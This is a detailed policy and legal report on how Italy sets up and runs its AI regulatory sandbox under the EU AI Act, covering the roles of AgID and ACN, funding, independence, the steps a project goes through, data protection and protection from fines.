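# Italy's AI regulatory sandboxes under ACN and AgID

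## What the law requires and how far Italy has got

An AI regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which a developer builds and tests an AI system for a limited time, with supervision and guidance from a public authority. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires every member state to have at least one. Italy requires two government agencies, the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), to run its sandbox together. The detailed rules are in a draft legislative decree that the government sent to Parliament in July 2026.

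### What a sandbox is for

The word "sandbox" comes from software, where programmers run untested code in an environment cut off from the live system. Financial regulators borrowed the word, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for new financial products in 2016. Italy later created one for banking, finance and insurance.

The AI Act defines a sandbox as a framework set up by a competent authority, in which providers and prospective providers can develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system, in real-world conditions where appropriate. Providers are those who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service. Participants follow a sandbox plan, agreed with the authority, which sets the project's aims, conditions, timetable and method.

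The AI Act grades AI systems by risk, bans a few uses and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk, so before selling it a company has to manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, document the system and arrange for human oversight. The Act states many of these duties in general terms, so the company may not know whether its test for bias against older applicants is good enough, and a wrong guess can lead to a redesign or a fine. Sandboxes exist so that the company can ask the authority while it can still change the product.

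Sandboxes also let the authority see new technology before it has to police it. Under Article 57(9) of the Act, they aim to give developers legal certainty, spread good practice, support innovation, provide evidence for later rule-making, and speed up access to the EU market, especially for small and medium-sized companies. The Act still applies to systems inside the sandbox, so developers can expect help with compliance but no general exemption.

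### The European duty and its date

Under Article 57(1), each member state must ensure that its competent authorities establish at least one AI sandbox at national level. A state can meet this obligation alone, jointly with other states, or by joining an existing sandbox that gives its territory an equivalent level of coverage. Italy has opted for a national sandbox.

The Act as adopted in 2024 required the sandbox to be operational by 2 August 2026. A statute creating the sandbox would hardly make it operational without staff, a procedure and some way for developers to apply.

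In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that reopened parts of the AI Act, including some of its deadlines. Article 57(1), as amended, determines whether a state without a working sandbox after 2 August 2026 is in breach. Italy's draft decree reached Parliament thirty days before that original deadline, leaving very little time to meet it.

### The two agencies

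AgID is the agency in charge of digitalising Italy's public administration, and ACN, founded in 2021, is responsible for national cybersecurity. Law 132/2025, Italy's AI law, made them the two national authorities for artificial intelligence. The draft decree, which Parliament received as Atto del Governo 421, sets out their powers. The Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) contains the government's explanation of each article.

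AgID is the "notifying authority", which means it assesses, designates and monitors the outside certifiers that must check some high-risk systems before they go on sale. It can audit these certifiers at regular intervals or for a particular reason, and it can restrict, suspend or withdraw their designation.

ACN is the general "market surveillance authority". It inspects AI systems, imposes penalties, handles the national registration of high-risk systems and serves as Italy's single point of contact for the AI Act. It can carry out inspections remotely or on site, with or without notice.

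Some supervision stays with other authorities. The Bank of Italy, the securities regulator CONSOB and the insurance regulator IVASS supervise certain high-risk systems in finance, such as those that assess creditworthiness or price insurance. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, supervises certain sensitive uses of AI in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes.

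Teresa Numerico, a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre University, has criticised the choice of AgID and ACN. In *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421* (2026), she told a committee of the Chamber of Deputies that two agencies would make the system cumbersome and prone to litigation. She also objected that neither agency is fully independent of the government, although both will have to supervise public administrations. In her view, the AI Act called for a single autonomous agency.

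The Act is more permissive on that last point than Numerico suggested. Article 70 allows a state to designate one or more authorities of each kind, so Italy was free to split the work. Her point about independence is harder to answer, since the same article requires the authorities to exercise their powers independently and impartially, and both agencies answer to the executive. The draft decree could not have settled the matter because Parliament had already chosen the agencies in Law 132/2025, as she acknowledged.

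### What Law 132/2025 provides

The law appeared in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) on 25 September 2025 and took effect on 10 October. The sandbox's legal basis is a single sentence, Article 20(1)(c), and most parts of that sentence affect its design.

The sentence on sandboxes requires AgID and ACN, "each within its own remit", to ensure that sandboxes are established and jointly managed. AgID therefore cannot run the sandbox alone and bring ACN in for security questions, nor can ACN treat it as part of its inspection work. The sentence contains no rule for resolving disagreements between them. It refers to sandboxes in the plural, which would allow more than one.

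Under Law 132/2025, the purpose of the sandboxes is to create AI systems that comply with national and EU law. The AI Act's list of aims is broader and also includes learning by the authorities and growth of the AI sector. Italy's sandboxes can still pursue those aims, because Article 1(2) of the Italian law requires it to be interpreted and applied in conformity with the AI Act. The mention of national law does not add obligations for developers, since under Article 3(5) the Italian law creates no duties for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act.

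ACN and AgID must consult the Ministry of Defence on systems with both civilian and military uses, and the Ministry of Justice on models and systems for use in judicial activity. This duty does not give either ministry a veto. The law does not cover purely military work, because Article 6 excludes activities that the armed forces carry out for national defence.

Article 20(1)(c) sets no opening date, budget or criteria for choosing projects, and it does not describe what happens inside the sandbox. It also does not mention the Garante, an omission that came up again when the government wrote the decree.

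Article 9 of the same law requires the Minister of Health to regulate the processing of personal data for research, including in "special" spaces for experimentation. These spaces are easy to confuse with AgID and ACN's sandbox, which is for developers who want to bring a compliant system to market.

### The power to fill in the rest

Article 24 of Law 132/2025 leaves the government to work out the details of adapting Italian law to the AI Act. Article 76 of the Italian Constitution allows Parliament to delegate its legislative power in this way for a defined subject and a limited time, provided that it sets guiding principles. The government then issues a legislative decree, which has the force of an ordinary statute.

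Three of the criteria in Article 24(2) are relevant to the sandbox, including letters (a) and (m). Letter (a) gives AgID and ACN all the supervisory, inspection and sanctioning powers in the AI Act, so the sandbox's hosts are also the country's principal enforcers. Letter (m) adds the power to demand information from providers and potential providers, and to check how they test high-risk systems in real-world conditions.

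Letter (c) concerns secondary rules, which rank below statute and which an authority can change without going back to Parliament. The government relied on it to let the designated authorities write implementing provisions, arguing that the technology and its markets change quickly. As a result, joint decrees of the two agencies are to settle much of what a sandbox applicant would want to know, including the eligibility criteria.

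Article 24(1) also fixes the procedure, which is summarised in the preamble to the Conferenza Unificata's *Parere, ai sensi dell'articolo 24, comma 1, della legge 23 settembre 2025* (2026). The government had twelve months from the law's entry into force, until 10 October 2026, to adopt decrees. Before adopting one, it had to obtain the opinions of the competent parliamentary committees, the Garante and the Conferenza Unificata, where the central government meets the regions, provinces and municipalities.

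The time limit can be extended in some cases. Article 24 refers to the general procedure for decrees that carry out EU law, in Article 31 of Law 234/2012. The committees have forty days, after which the government may proceed without them. If those forty days end within the last thirty days of the delegation, or later, the government gains three more months. Forty days from 3 July ended on 12 August, well before the last thirty days began, so the ordinary timetable would not have triggered the extension. A decree issued after the limit without an extension could be challenged before the Constitutional Court.

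### The decree's progress

The cabinet gave preliminary approval to two drafts on 10 June 2026 (Consiglio dei Ministri, *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026*, 2026). The one with the sandbox deals with the powers of the national authorities and the use of AI in training, work, health care and public administration. The other, Atto del Governo 418, carries out a separate part of the delegation and does not affect how the sandbox works.

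Preliminary approval of the decrees does not change the law. It starts a round of opinions, after which the cabinet must vote again. Some of the publicity nevertheless described the framework as already in place. Alfredo Mantovano, undersecretary at the Prime Minister's office, announced that the decrees and Law 132/2025 made Italy the first nation with a comprehensive national framework for AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a wire report from the same day. *Italia steps up efforts on the AI Act*, by P.Sol., likewise described Italy as the first member state to "adopt" such a framework.

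On 3 July the minister for relations with Parliament, Luca Ciriani, sent the draft to the president of the Senate. Citing urgency, he asked the committees to begin at once, although the opinions of the Conferenza unificata, the Garante, ACN and AgID were missing. He promised to forward them as they came in. Of these, Article 24(1) requires only the opinions of the Conferenza unificata and the Garante, but the agencies' views matter in practice because AgID and ACN will have to make the sandbox work.

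The Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026) followed on 14 July. It was favourable, subject to four conditions, one of which concerns the sandbox. Article 26 of the draft decree, which creates the sandbox, gave the Garante no role in projects that use personal data. The Garante found this at odds with Article 57(10) of the AI Act, which says data protection authorities must be associated with such projects, and asked the government to amend Article 26.

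The objection is well founded. AgID and ACN would have to involve the Garante even if the decree never mentioned it, because an EU regulation applies directly, but there would be no settled procedure for doing so. A company testing a medical or recruitment system on real people's data could not tell from the decree when the Garante would get involved or what the Garante could ask for.

The Conferenza Unificata also gave a favourable opinion, on 20 July. To speed this up, the government had a technical meeting brought forward and obtained an extraordinary session three days before the next ordinary one. The provinces and municipalities had sent comments on four articles, including Article 26. The regions made one formal request, on Article 7, which covers agreements between authorities. They asked that when an agreement affects regional or local administrations, the bodies representing those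 administrations receive it before it is adopted. The government accepted.

By then the draft was before the Chamber of Deputies' ninth (transport and telecommunications) and tenth (productive activities) committees, sitting jointly. They heard testimony from the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione (*Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, 2026). Numerico's testimony is dated 21 July.

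On 21 July 2026, twelve days before the AI Act's original deadline, the decree still needed the cabinet's final approval, the signature of the President of the Republic and publication in the Gazzetta Ufficiale. The table shows the position on that date. Its article numbers come from the July draft and may differ in any final text.

| Instrument | Position | What it means for the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
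| AI Act, Article 57(1) | In force | At least one national sandbox, originally operational by 2 August 2026; the Digital Omnibus may affect the date |
| Law 132/2025, Article 20(1)(c) | In force since 10 October 2025 | AgID and ACN must establish and manage sandboxes jointly |
| Law 132/2025, Article 24 | In force | The government may legislate until 10 October 2026, unless the limit is extended |
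| Implementing decree, Articles 26–31 | Draft before Parliament | Creates the Italian AI sandbox and the bodies that run it |
| Joint decrees of AgID and ACN | Still to be written | Eligibility criteria, services and working rules |

As of July 2026, there were no rules in place for a call for applicants under this design. The decree has to take effect first, and then ACN and AgID have to decide who may apply.

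## Who runs the sandbox and who pays for it

The government issued the decree on 7 October 2026 as Legislative Decree 179/2026, three days before its power to legislate was due to expire, and the decree took effect on 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*. The final text has 54 articles, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026). The July draft had 51, so the sandbox articles may have new numbers.

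Articles 26 to 28 of the July draft divide the running of the Italian AI sandbox among a Coordination Committee at the Prime Minister's office, an Operating Group drawn equally from AgID and ACN, and the directors general of the two agencies. The Committee sets the direction, the Operating Group deals with applicants, and the directors general write the detailed rules. They have to do most of this with the agencies' existing staff and money.

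### The Coordination Committee

Law 132/2025 created the Committee to coordinate the two agencies with each other and with the rest of the administration. Under Article 20(3), as published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, its members are the directors general of AgID and ACN and the head of the Department for Digital Transformation at the Prime Minister's office. Senior representatives of the financial authorities join them when a question falls within those authorities' remit. The members receive no pay or expenses for this work.

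The draft decree adds the sandbox to the Committee's tasks. Under Article 27, the Committee decides on strategy, issues general guidelines and sets the order in which the sandbox selects providers. It could, for instance, favour software for hospitals in the first round. The Committee can consult interested parties before deciding, and the Operating Group supports it.

Article 12 gives the Committee some influence over the agencies' other work. It can issue common guidance on their cooperation agreements and published guidelines, including guidelines on sandboxes. AgID and ACN must tell the Committee when they sign such agreements. They also send their annual reports on the sandbox through the Committee to the Prime Minister's office, which can use them to consider changes in the law. The Garante has no seat on the Committee, although Article 12 leaves its powers unchanged.

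Another body is called the "Comitato di coordinamento", but its founding decree gives it no role in the sandbox. The Prime Minister's office set it up on 6 May 2026 to update the national AI strategy for 2026–2028 (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026). Its thirteen officials and experts work under the undersecretary for technological innovation until 31 January 2027 at the latest, unless the undersecretary reactivates the committee.

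### The Operating Group

An applicant would mostly deal with the Operating Group, which AgID and ACN create by joint decree. Article 28(4) gives the Group all the tasks needed to make the sandbox work, from checking whether applications are admissible to selecting projects and monitoring sandbox plans. Agreeing the plan with the participant comes between selection and monitoring, so the Group would handle that too.

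The members can bring in other public administrations for extra expertise, and they involve universities and research centres in individual projects. The Ministry of University and Research helps define the technical and scientific requirements for projects in its field. The financial authorities attend meetings on systems for banks, insurers and other financial institutions.

### The joint decrees

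Neither director general can issue the joint decrees alone. The July draft calls for them on four subjects.

| Subject | Article in the July draft | What the decree has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Access and operation | 26(2) | How providers get in, how the agencies manage the sandbox, and how small companies and start-ups receive priority |
| Creation of the Operating Group | 28(1) | The formal establishment of the Group |
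| Composition and methods of the Operating Group | 28(5) | Who belongs to the Group and how it works |
| Services and eligibility | 26(3) and 28(5) | What help the sandbox offers and which projects qualify, in line with the European Commission's common rules |

The agencies could combine several of these subjects in one decree. The order matters somewhat, because the Group must exist before it can examine applications, and companies need to know the eligibility criteria before they can apply.

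The government's explanation of the articles, in the Senato della Repubblica file, gives no deadline for any of the joint decrees. By contrast, Article 10 of the June version, the Governo italiano's *Schema di decreto legislativo*, allows ninety days for a decree on the cost of inspecting products that break the rules. A ninety-day limit for the sandbox, counted from 23 October 2026, would have ended on 21 January 2027. Without a deadline, the main pressure on the agencies comes from the AI Act's requirement that a sandbox be operational.

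### Selection and deadlock

The Committee and the Operating Group both help choose participants. Under Article 27, the Committee decides the "order of selection" of providers, and under Article 28, the Group selects projects. These tasks are compatible if "order of selection" means a ranking of project types. For example, the Committee might put medical software ahead of retail software, and the Group would then choose among the medical applications. But if the Committee ranks named applicants, the Group's choice becomes little more than a proposal.

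A ranking of types seems the more natural reading, since Article 27 covers the "strategic management" of the sandbox and Article 28 its "operational management". The joint decree on access could confirm this. It should also state who signs the final decision, because a rejected company needs to know whose decision to challenge before an administrative court.

Equal membership prevents either agency from outvoting the other, but it also lets either one block a project. For example, ACN's members might consider a facial recognition system too risky to test on the public while AgID's members want to admit it. The government's explanation of Article 28 mentions no casting vote or other procedure for resolving such a disagreement.

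Under Article 8 of the draft, the Ministry of Enterprises convenes a technical meeting of the administrations involved when ACN and a product safety authority disagree about which of them is competent. The sandbox lacks a similar procedure, for no obvious reason.

AgID and ACN could take a deadlock to the Coordination Committee, where their directors general sit with an official of the Prime Minister's office. If the Committee decided by majority, that official would often have the deciding vote and could end up choosing between companies. Law 400/1988 also lets the Prime Minister refer disagreements between administrations to the cabinet, but this would be a heavy procedure for one start-up's application.

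A simpler solution would be a rule in the joint decree on the Group's methods. The chair could alternate between the agencies, or ACN could make the final decision on security and AgID on other matters. The Group will need some rule like this to answer applicants on time, since Article 58 of the AI Act calls for a decision within three months of an application.

### Money and staff

Article 57(4) of the AI Act requires member states to ensure that the authorities allocate sufficient resources to their sandboxes. Article 70(3), which applies to all the work of the national authorities, requires them to have adequate technical, financial and human resources, including enough permanently available staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Member states must report to the Commission every two years on whether these resources are adequate.

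The Italian rules provide little new money for running the sandbox. Article 27 of Law 132/2025 requires public administrations to apply the law with the resources they already have, except for a small pilot project at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Article 23 authorises up to €1 billion of public investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies, but that money is not for the authorities that supervise them.

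The decree also gives AgID its new functions under a financial neutrality clause, according to the Governo italiano's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), the technical report on the June version. The clause requires AgID to carry out these functions without adding to public spending, so it cannot count on a new appropriation to recruit staff for the sandbox.

Members of the Operating Group receive no fees, allowances or expenses. Agency officials keep their normal salaries, but the Group's work comes on top of their other duties. Supervising a project properly takes a good deal of time, because somebody has to read the technical documentation, discuss the tests with the developer, follow the results and write the exit report. The ban on expenses could also make it harder to supervise tests in a hospital or factory far from Rome, unless the agencies cover travel another way.

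The government acknowledges in its explanation of Article 25 of the draft decree that AgID has "persistent" staff shortages while its AI functions are growing in number and complexity. To address this, the draft lets AgID keep the fines it imposes. The money goes into the state budget, and the Minister of Economy then reassigns all of it to AgID, which must give priority to its activities under the decree, including the sandbox.

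Fines are an unreliable way to pay for a sandbox. AgID can impose them mainly within the certification system, for example when a certifier lacks independence or carries out its assessments badly. Italy will probably have few certifiers, and if they do their work well, AgID will collect very little. Fines also come only after somebody has broken the rules, but the Operating Group needs its staff before the first application arrives.

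ACN can expect more from this source because it supervises a much larger group of companies. The fines it imposes also return to it through the state budget, but Article 25 gives priority to its supervisory functions. If money is tight, ACN could reasonably spend it on inspectors before sandbox advisers.

Charging participants would not solve the funding problem. Article 58 of the AI Act calls for free access for small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, apart from exceptional costs that the authorities may recover fairly and proportionately. Larger companies could pay, but they are not the sandbox's priority.

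The AI Act does not specify a budget or staffing level, so these arrangements do not by themselves put Italy in breach. The agencies might manage a few projects a year by moving people from other work. An agency with a persistent staff shortage would probably struggle to run a larger programme this way, and a sandbox that takes months to answer participants' questions would hardly meet the requirement of sufficient resources.

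### Independence from the government

Numerico's objection that AgID and ACN lack independence is particularly relevant to the sandbox, because all three members of the Committee that sets its priorities answer to the government. Under Decree-Law 82/2021, the Prime Minister appoints ACN's director general and can dismiss them. AgID works under the direction and supervision of the Prime Minister or a delegated minister. The Committee's third member heads a department of the Prime Minister's office.

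Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but it can reasonably be read as allowing them to be part of the executive. EU data protection law is stricter. It requires supervisory authorities to act with "complete independence", and in 2010 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany for subjecting some of its data protection authorities to state scrutiny. The AI Act does not use that phrase for its national authorities in general. Italy also leaves the most sensitive uses to the Garante, which is independent of the government.

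Setting priorities for the sandbox is partly a political task, and a government may properly want more projects in health care or manufacturing. The risk of bias is greater when the applicant is a ministry or a state-controlled company, because the officials assessing the project may answer to the same people as those proposing it. Applicants who think they have been treated unfairly can go to the administrative courts, but a court usually rules after the places have been filled. The joint decrees could protect applicants earlier by requiring published criteria and written reasons for each decision.

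### ACN as adviser and inspector

Companies might worry that if they tell ACN's sandbox advisers about a weakness in a product, the agency's inspectors will hear of it and fine them. This worry could keep companies out of the sandbox, since participation is voluntary, or lead them to show the authorities only what already works.

ACN has a dual role because the AI Act has the competent authorities establish the sandboxes and, in Article 57(11), preserves their supervisory and corrective powers over the projects inside. They need those powers to stop a test that puts people in danger. Participants also benefit, because guidance is more useful when it comes from the authority that will later judge the product. Under Article 57(7), that authority must take the exit report positively into account, and the Act shields participants from fines if they keep to the sandbox plan and follow the guidance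 in good faith.

Article 28(6) of the draft adds another, limited safeguard by requiring AgID and ACN to keep sandbox information confidential, in line with Article 78 of the AI Act. This protects a company's trade secrets from its competitors, but it does not clearly prevent one office of ACN from passing information to another.

Article 7 of the draft requires AgID and the market surveillance authorities to sign agreements for the full and timely exchange of useful information. Article 34 allows such exchanges to override official secrecy if they comply with data protection law and are necessary and proportionate. Information from a sandbox project might therefore reach authorities that had no part in it. Article 16 also lets ACN open supervisory proceedings after a report from another authority.

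The agencies could reduce the problem by keeping sandbox staff separate from inspectors and by stating when information may pass between them. These rules would have to make an exception for serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The agencies could put the rules in the joint decree on the Operating Group's methods. ACN could also include them in the regulation on its inspection powers, which it would propose to the Prime Minister under Article 15 of the draft.

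## How a project enters, is tested and leaves

Four sets of rules govern a project's path through the Italian AI sandbox. Articles 57 to 60 of the AI Act set out the basic rights and duties, and a Commission regulation under Article 58 adds common rules for sandboxes across the EU. The Italian decree gives the daily work to the Operating Group, and AgID and ACN are to supply the remaining detail in joint decrees.

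The Commission adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 on 10 November 2026 and published it the next day. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, member states should have a sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline (Europalov, *KI-forordningen*, 2026). The change follows the Digital Omnibus, which the Council gave final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

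The step-by-step procedure comes from the *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft that the European Commission opened for comment in December 2025. The final recitals keep most of the draft's scheme but change several points, and the final articles may differ in other places. The Italian provisions and article numbers come from the June and July drafts, and Legislative Decree 179/2026 may have changed them.

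| Step | AI Act | Commission's rules (details from the 2025 draft) | Italian decree (draft) | Left to a joint decree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Open to any provider or prospective provider, alone or with partners | Application form; two eligibility conditions | Operating Group checks admissibility | How and when to apply |
| Selection | Fair and transparent criteria; answer within three months | Five criteria; right of appeal | Operating Group selects; Coordination Committee sets priorities | Any extra criteria; how small firms' priority works |
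| Sandbox plan | Participant and authority agree it | Minimum contents | Operating Group approves it | Services on offer |
| Testing | Conditions for personal data and real-world tests | Real-world testing plan is part of the sandbox plan | ACN can inspect real-world tests without notice | Working methods |
| Monitoring | Power to suspend | Secure records; grounds for suspension | Logs, audits and change tracking | Technical details |
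| Exit | Written proof on request; exit report | Contents; report within two months | Annual reports on the results | Procedure for issuing the documents |

### Getting in

Developers can apply alone or with deployers and other partners, under the amended text of *Article 58* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission's draft requires the applicant to be a public or private provider or prospective provider. It also requires that the system not yet be on the market or in service, unless the provider will substantially modify it. A company that only wants an official opinion on a finished product does not qualify. Nor does a hospital that only buys diagnostic software, although it could join the developer's application.

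Eligible projects then compete for places. Under the draft, authorities are to consider whether a project faces a regulatory or practical problem that calls for a sandbox, how much the authorities and the sector could learn from it, and how far it serves the public interest and EU policy. They are also to consider the proposal's maturity and economic viability, and how innovative the system is.

Under the final recitals, an existing technology can count as innovative if the developer applies it to a new field, and so can a new way of complying with the law. The recitals also let authorities weigh a proposal's maturity against their own capacity, so a short-staffed Operating Group could prefer projects that are nearly ready to test.

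AgID and ACN can add criteria, but these must be reasonable, proportionate and justified. The two agencies should also use the templates of the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, and adjust them only where strictly necessary. This leaves less discretion for the joint decrees than the Italian drafts suggest.

Small and medium-sized firms have priority if they meet the criteria and have an office or branch in the EU. The Operating Group could reserve places for them, give them extra points, or use their size only to break ties. These methods would produce quite different results, and the Italian draft leaves the choice to a joint decree. Small mid-caps, which are one size larger, have priority only in the sandboxes that the Commission's AI Office may set up.

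The final recitals give public bodies the same free access as small firms. The authorities can charge other companies no more than the actual cost of the services. They should itemise any exceptional costs and warn participants of them in advance.

Applicants can appeal against a rejection. The recitals call for a hearing, access to the file and a reasoned decision, and Italy's general law on administrative procedure, Law 241/1990, already contains similar guarantees.

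### The sandbox plan

After selection, the participant and the Operating Group agree on the sandbox plan. The European Commission draft requires the plan to cover the aims, timetable and safeguards against risk, and to state whether the project involves personal data and whether the data protection authority needs to take part.

The plan lists the legal requirements that the project will examine. Participants should read that list carefully because they remain responsible for complying with any EU law that the sandbox does not supervise. If the plan for a diagnostic tool covers the AI Act's rules on data quality but not medical device law, the company must still comply with medical device law, without help from the sandbox.

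A project's length depends on its complexity and the authority's capacity, and neither the Act nor the draft sets a maximum. The two sides can agree on an extension up to 30 days before the planned end.

Participants must also mark any confidential information in the plan, as best they can. The draft presumes that the authorities may disclose anything left unmarked. Article 78 of the Act still protects trade secrets, but a developer that forgot to mark a training method would be in a weaker position if the authorities described it in a public summary.

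### Reusing personal data

Data protection law limits the use of personal data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. Article 59 of the AI Act permits some reuse inside a sandbox for systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, public safety, the environment, energy, transport and public services.

To use personal data under Article 59, a developer must need it to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and must be unable to use anonymous or synthetic data instead. The developer must keep the data in a separate, protected environment, log the processing, and delete the data when the project or the retention period ends. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. For instance, a developer could train a tumour detector on a hospital's old scans, but could not use the results to change those patients' treatment.

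The Commission's final recitals call for data protection authorities to supervise the processing of personal data for development, training or testing. In Italy that authority is the Garante, and AgID and ACN cannot supervise in its place. Its objection to Article 26 of the Italian draft therefore concerned a practical step in many projects.

### Tests in real-world conditions

In a real-world test, the developer tries the system on actual cases, such as job applications, before releasing it. Article 58(4) requires the authority and the participant to agree on specific safeguards for fundamental rights, health and safety.

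Article 60 sets more detailed conditions. Its title refers to tests outside sandboxes, but Article 76 requires the market surveillance authority, normally ACN, to check that sandbox tests comply with it too. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw without giving a reason. Qualified staff must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. A test outside a sandbox can last up to six months and be extended by up to six more, but ACN can waive this limit for a sandbox project.

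Article 15(2) of the Italian government's June draft lets ACN check how developers conduct these tests, including through unannounced inspections. The financial authorities have the same powers over tests of high-risk systems at financial institutions. An unannounced inspector can see whether staff review the system's recommendations or simply accept them, which would be hard to tell from a written report.

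Amendments extending real-world testing have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The Commission's recitals allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in some products with their own safety regimes, such as cars and aircraft, only once the sector's own law includes the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

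### Monitoring and suspension

The June draft lets the Operating Group use logs, audits and change tracking to check that a project keeps to its plan. Logs record what the system did, and audits check the work against the plan and the law. Change tracking records each modification, which matters because developers often alter an AI system during a project. If they retrain a model after testing it for bias, the earlier result may no longer apply.

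The National Research Council (CNR) can also carry out independent technical checks under separate protocols. The draft does not specify what the logs must contain, how long the authorities keep them or how often audits take place. The joint decrees would have to cover this, preferably before developers start building, because adding logging to a finished system is expensive.

The authorities can suspend the test or the whole project, temporarily or permanently, if a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights emerges that cannot be effectively mitigated. They must inform the AI Office under Article 57(11) (*Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, ai-act-law.eu). The Commission's draft also allows suspension if the plan is breached or if the participant makes a reasoned request.

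A deadlock between AgID and ACN would be more serious during testing than at selection, because a harmful test might continue while they disagreed. ACN could still intervene alone as market surveillance authority.

### What the participant takes away

When the project ends, the authorities evaluate it against the plan. The participant can ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The authorities also write an exit report, which the Commission's draft requires within two months. The report covers the main legal questions and their solutions, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar systems.

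Certifiers and market surveillance authorities must take both documents positively into account and, to a reasonable extent, speed up the conformity assessment, which checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A certifier might accept a well-documented accuracy test from the sandbox instead of repeating it, but would still need to examine anything the project did not cover.

Neither document is a certificate of conformity. According to the Commission's final recitals, leaving the sandbox does not create a presumption that the system complies or amount to approval for sale. The provider of a high-risk system still has to complete the conformity assessment and sign its own declaration of conformity.

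The sandbox authorities can publish the full exit report only if the participant agrees, but the Commission's draft lets them publish non-confidential findings without that agreement. The draft also requires them to give market surveillance authorities further information on request once the system is on the market. Even if ACN separated its sandbox staff from its inspectors, a later inspection could therefore still use some of what a participant had disclosed.

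### Protection from fines

Under Article 57(12), the authorities cannot impose AI Act fines on a prospective provider that observes the sandbox plan and terms of participation and follows their guidance in good faith. This protection matters most in real-world tests, because Article 2(8) already excludes other research, testing and development from the Act until a system is released.

Companies fear that a sandbox will not protect them from fines under other laws, such as the EU's medical device rules, according to *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026). The fear is partly justified, because Article 57(12) extends the sandbox's protection to fines under another law only if the authority responsible for that law was actively involved in supervising the project and gave guidance on compliance. Companies therefore have their own reason to want the Garante involved, since without it they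 could follow all of ACN's advice and still face a data protection fine.

The protection covers only fines. Participants remain liable under EU and national law for damage their experiments cause to other people, and ACN can still order them to correct a system.

### Annual reports

AgID and ACN must report each year to the AI Office and the European AI Board on the sandbox's results, including good practices, incidents and lessons learned. Article 57(16) also requires recommendations on how to run sandboxes and, where relevant, on changes to the Act. The authorities must publish the reports or summaries online.

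The annual reports are also useful to companies that never enter the sandbox. If several developers struggle with the same rule on bias testing, the authorities can explain the solution to everyone else. Participants can keep their exit reports private, so the annual report may be the only public account of some projects.

Under Article 31 of the June draft, the first report is due in the year after the sandbox is established. If the decree itself established the sandbox when it took effect in October 2026, AgID and ACN would have to report in 2027, possibly before they had admitted anyone.

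### A hypothetical example

Suppose a firm with an annual turnover of €4 million builds a system that ranks applicants for public benefits, such as rent support. It applies to the sandbox with a municipality as its partner. The firm is the provider and the municipality is the deployer. The AI Act classes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, but it lets providers check the compliance of these systems themselves. The firm therefore does not need an outside certifier, and it would mainly use the exit report in its dealings with ACN.

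The June draft sets the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small ones. For this firm, the maximum is 3% of €4 million, or €120,000. ACN could impose such a fine only once the relevant duties apply. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have delayed the duties for this type of system until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and the amended Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

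The firm first tests the system on old applications from the municipality's archive. Article 59 could allow this because the project aims to improve a public service. The firm finds that the system ranks people with irregular incomes too low. The Operating Group advises it to change how the system measures income and to have an official review every low ranking. The firm and the municipality then try the system on new applicants who have agreed to take part. People who depend on rent support may feel unable to refuse, so the municipality has to make clear that refusing will not affect their application.

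| What happens next | AI Act fine for the firm? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The firm follows the plan and the advice, but ACN later finds the reviews inadequate | No | It acted in good faith on official guidance |
| The firm drops the reviews to save time | Possible, up to €120,000 | It ignored the guidance |
| The firm tests the system in a second municipality that the plan does not mention | Possible, up to €120,000 | It departed from the plan |
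| After leaving, the firm sells a substantially changed version that breaks the rules | Possible, up to €120,000 | The sandbox did not cover that version |
| The firm follows the plan, but an applicant wrongly loses support and sues | No | The firm may still have to pay compensation |

If the firm gave the authorities misleading information in reply to a request, it could also face a separate fine of up to 1% of turnover, or €40,000.

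The position is less clear if the firm leaves the sandbox, sells the same version and turns out to have broken a rule despite following the Operating Group's advice on it. Article 57(12) sets no end date for the protection, but its conditions concern conduct in the sandbox, so the firm could not safely rely on it. ACN would still struggle to justify a heavy fine for following official advice, and it would have to take the exit report into account.

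Data protection fines could be much larger. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets its top ceiling at €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, and has no lower ceiling for small firms. A fine must still be proportionate, and a firm of this size would be very unlikely to receive the maximum. The sandbox removes the risk only if the Garante takes an active part and the firm follows its guidance.

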